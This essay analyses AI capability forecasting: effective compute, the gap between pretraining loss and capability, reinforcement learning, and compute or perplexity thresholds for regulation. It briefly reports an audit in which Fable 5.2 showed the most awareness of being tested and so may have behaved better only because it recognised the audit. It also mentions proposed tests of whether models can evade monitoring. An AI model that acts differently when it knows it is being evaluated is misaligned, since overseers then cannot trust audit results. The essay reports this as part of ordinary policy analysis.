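An improvement like UL2R is worth a few months of progress. A forecaster who extrapolates past capability trends should usually not add it separately, because those trends already include many improvements of this kind. A bigger problem is that scaling laws predict loss, and since 2024 loss and ability have often changed at very different rates.

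### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and methods in a single quantity, *effective compute*:

effective compute = C × G

C is physical training compute, and G is the compute-equivalent gain of the methods over a fixed reference, such as typical 2022 methods. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as the reference, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

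A forecaster fits a curve relating past scores to effective compute, projects C and G forward, and reads the future score off the curve. The same approach can explain past progress. Epoch AI combines the trend in its Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

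G is the less certain input. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the efficiency of training methods also doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year. With the 1.57-fold annual gain that Patel and Han measured, effective compute grows 6.4-fold a year. After four years, the two forecasts differ by about a factor of ten.

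Using one value of G also assumes that a method helps equally on every measure. UL2 is a counterexample, since its gain was near 1 on next-token loss and much larger on one-shot summarization.

### What is a one-off gain worth in time?

If compute grows by a factor g each year, growth alone would match a one-off gain of G after

t = ln G / ln g years

The table applies this to three savings rates for U-PaLM: the published 2.35, the rounded 2, and 1.7, which excludes the small CB test.

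| One-off gain | Compute grows 4.1× a year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Effective compute grows 11.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.5 months | 4.0 months | 9.2 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 | 5.9 months | 5.2 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| 2.35 | 7.3 months | 6.4 months | 14.8 months | 4.2 months |

Fivefold growth is Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020. The twofold column is hypothetical, but it shows that an efficiency gain saves more time when hardware growth slows.

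The last column is the relevant one for predicting when a capability will arrive. Hardware growth alone would take about six months to match a twofold gain, but other methods would also improve in that time, so the gain brings the capability forward by only about three and a half months. Every later date moves forward by the same amount, because the gain happens once and doesn't change the rate of progress.

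A gain that grows with scale would have a larger effect than a constant one. If the new method's scaling exponent were 10% higher than the old method's, a twofold gain would become about fourfold after five years in which compute grew 4.1-fold per year.

### Does loss predict what a finished model can do?

Model size doesn't reliably predict capabilities. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That is an outsider's guess about OpenAI's opinion, but later figures show a similar mismatch between size and capability.

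In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan led the 2020 study behind the first scaling law for language models and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article:

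| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

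The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The index scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

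GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model, so GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and has a loss 0.028 lower, as we would expect if loss predicts ability among models with similar later training. But one pair of models is weak evidence. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as describing loss as a lower bound on capability rather than an upper one.

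Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we wouldn't know which abilities to expect. According to OpenAI, fluent conversation appeared at a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known these levels in advance, and expects major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 without knowing what they will be.

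Forecasting is also harder because the entropy of the text, the lowest loss a model can reach, is unknown. As the loss approaches this floor, further drops get smaller even if the model keeps improving quickly, and a forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining scaling laws don't account for anything a developer does after pretraining. A second stage of training that uses little compute can raise a finished model's scores, as UL2R did on tasks like Navigate, so test results at release aren't an upper limit on what the model can do. *Reinforcement learning* usually improves a model much more. The model attempts problems such as programming tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

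A reasoning model can also use more compute at inference by writing a longer chain of reasoning. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, about 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. The curve for reinforcement-learning compute was about half as steep, so the same rise from training alone would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. These results come from one model on one test, and later training methods may do better.

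The slope is shallow partly because reinforcement learning can provide very little information per attempt. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, an attempt of 10,000 tokens teaches the model at most one bit. In pretraining, a loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token.

Reinforcement learning could still bring fast progress at first, because developers started from a small base. Suppose it initially takes 1% as much compute as pretraining. A hundredfold increase then only doubles total training compute, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Some of the recent gains may therefore have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was a small share of the total, which developers can't repeat, although better training problems and methods could keep progress going.

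Forecasters need separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Compute has a different rate of return in each, so a single total would hide the effect of moving compute between them.

### The record since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human.

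Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, though OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the first change. OpenAI's pretraining loss is stronger evidence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that this loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most progress in that period to reasoning and to training after pretraining.

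A change of tokeniser may have hidden some progress in pretraining by making the loss look flatter than it was. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 225 nats. If the tokeniser splits it into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token, but if a larger vocabulary splits it into 225 tokens, the loss is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

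The pattern reversed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), METR noted that the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much.

Any forecast depends heavily on which trend it extrapolates. OpenAI's best internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 in February or March 2027. At the older rate, it would get there between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

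Pachocki attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. gw (2026) similarly argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, two years of research produced results all at the same time, just as OpenAI resumed scaling up pretraining, which it had previously failed to do.

Anthropic's losses fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the internal model of November, about 2.4 times as fast, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The increase in speed was smaller if we count only released models. A discovery that spread quickly through the industry should have produced more similar increases at the two companies, though a few models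 from each aren't enough evidence to settle the question.

METR's newest results show no slowdown in abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Anyone forecasting from physical compute alone, which grows 4.1-fold a year, would have to explain why the horizon grows so much faster.

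Individual horizon estimates are very noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, according to Understanding AI. At the current pace, that range covers about 13 months of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. The trend is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified tasks, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do three days of an engineer's work.

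### Are efficiency gains already in the trend?

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that forecasts based on training compute are too low. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

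Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a frontier model would use nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, more than 35 times McCandlish's upper limit. Other developers may use far more compute than Anthropic, but a forecaster who looked only at training compute would have badly underestimated Claude's capabilities.

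But developers also use compute to make training more efficient. They run experiments to find better methods, and they use existing models to generate training data. For this reason, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, while arguing that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. If research compute has grown along with training compute, past capability trends already include these efficiency gains. Adding a separate twofold efficiency gain for a method like UL2R to a forecast based on those trends would then count part of the progress twice.

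The two views give similar forecasts if compute keeps growing at its old rate, but they diverge if growth slows. Suppose annual compute growth drops from 4.1-fold to twofold. If efficiency still improves 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year. If efficiency (G) instead depends on compute (C) as the old growth rates imply, with G ∝ C^0.74, effective compute grows only 3.3-fold a year. After three years, total growth is about 180-fold in the first case and 37-fold in the second.

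We can't tell from Anthropic's disclosures which of these cases is true, because the company hasn't said how much compute it spends on research. The disclosures do show that the size of a single run is a bad measure of the resources behind a model.

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between efficiency and compute. According to a summary of METR's investigation at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), recent progress has been about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Efficiency could keep rising even with little growth in compute if these systems mainly choose better experiments, but compute would remain a constraint if they mainly run more experiments.

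For the next year or so, extrapolating the capability trend directly seems safer than multiplying separate estimates of compute and efficiency. Direct extrapolation works less well over longer periods, when compute growth might slow or AI might take over much more of the research.

### What happens to legal compute thresholds?

Laws that define frontier models by training compute have a related problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as 凤凰网 notes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

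As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute and stay below a fixed compute threshold. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.2 years. At 1.57-fold a year, the same reduction takes 5.1 years.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would cover more models now, but further efficiency gains would allow capable models to be trained below it too. McCandlish therefore also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research.

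Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most frontier AI laws are based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced abilities, even though developers were already turning to reasoning at inference. SB 53 does count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a threshold in training FLOP can't account for capability that a model gains when its users let it reason for longer.

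### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposes to use perplexity instead. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman support the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

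Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects efficiency gains as well as compute. A better optimiser and a larger training run both lower it. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as most benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and errors in the questions make scores much above 93% practically impossible, according to Understanding AI.

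Kaplan considers loss useful for research and forecasting but objects to basing a limit on it. In OpenAI's data, a limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that such a limit would encourage developers to use smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

Anthropic's evidence for that last concern is preliminary. Among four models that went through later training together, an automated audit found the most misbehaviour in Haiku 5.5 (3.19, where lower is better) and the least in Fable 5.2 (2.67), which has a larger and stronger pretrained base. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, according to 凤凰网, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit.

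Different training objectives also make forecasting harder, because the training losses of UL2, causal and masked-diffusion models aren't comparable. Each objective sets a different prediction task, and losses are comparable only if the models predict the same text under the same conditions and the losses are in the same units.

Testing every model on next-token prediction gives a common measure, but it favours models trained for that task. In the small UL2 experiments, the T5-like model had a much higher next-token loss than the GPT-like one but did better on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning. Under a limit based on next-token loss, it would have counted as far less capable.

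A developer could exploit this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even if it is otherwise extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice such a model, but a switch to masked prediction or an unusual tokeniser could have a legitimate purpose.

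The learning rate is an even harder case. Kaplan lists changes to its final decay among the ways to make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, the final decay lowered the loss by 0.07 to 0.11 nats, but models trained without it did better after fine-tuning. A developer might therefore skip the decay to get a better fine-tuned model, and so appear to be further from the limit. For comparison, the entire improvement in loss from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.143, though on different text.

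Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect the data and algorithms, then train a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured once all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI accelerates AI research.

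Despite the weaknesses, Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, mainly because it would slow development and could be improved later. Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better methods that the limit stopped developers from using in frontier models. If developers then relaxed or broke the limit, they could apply the accumulated methods all at once. Capabilities could jump back towards the old trend, and a forecast based on the slower years would miss the jump.
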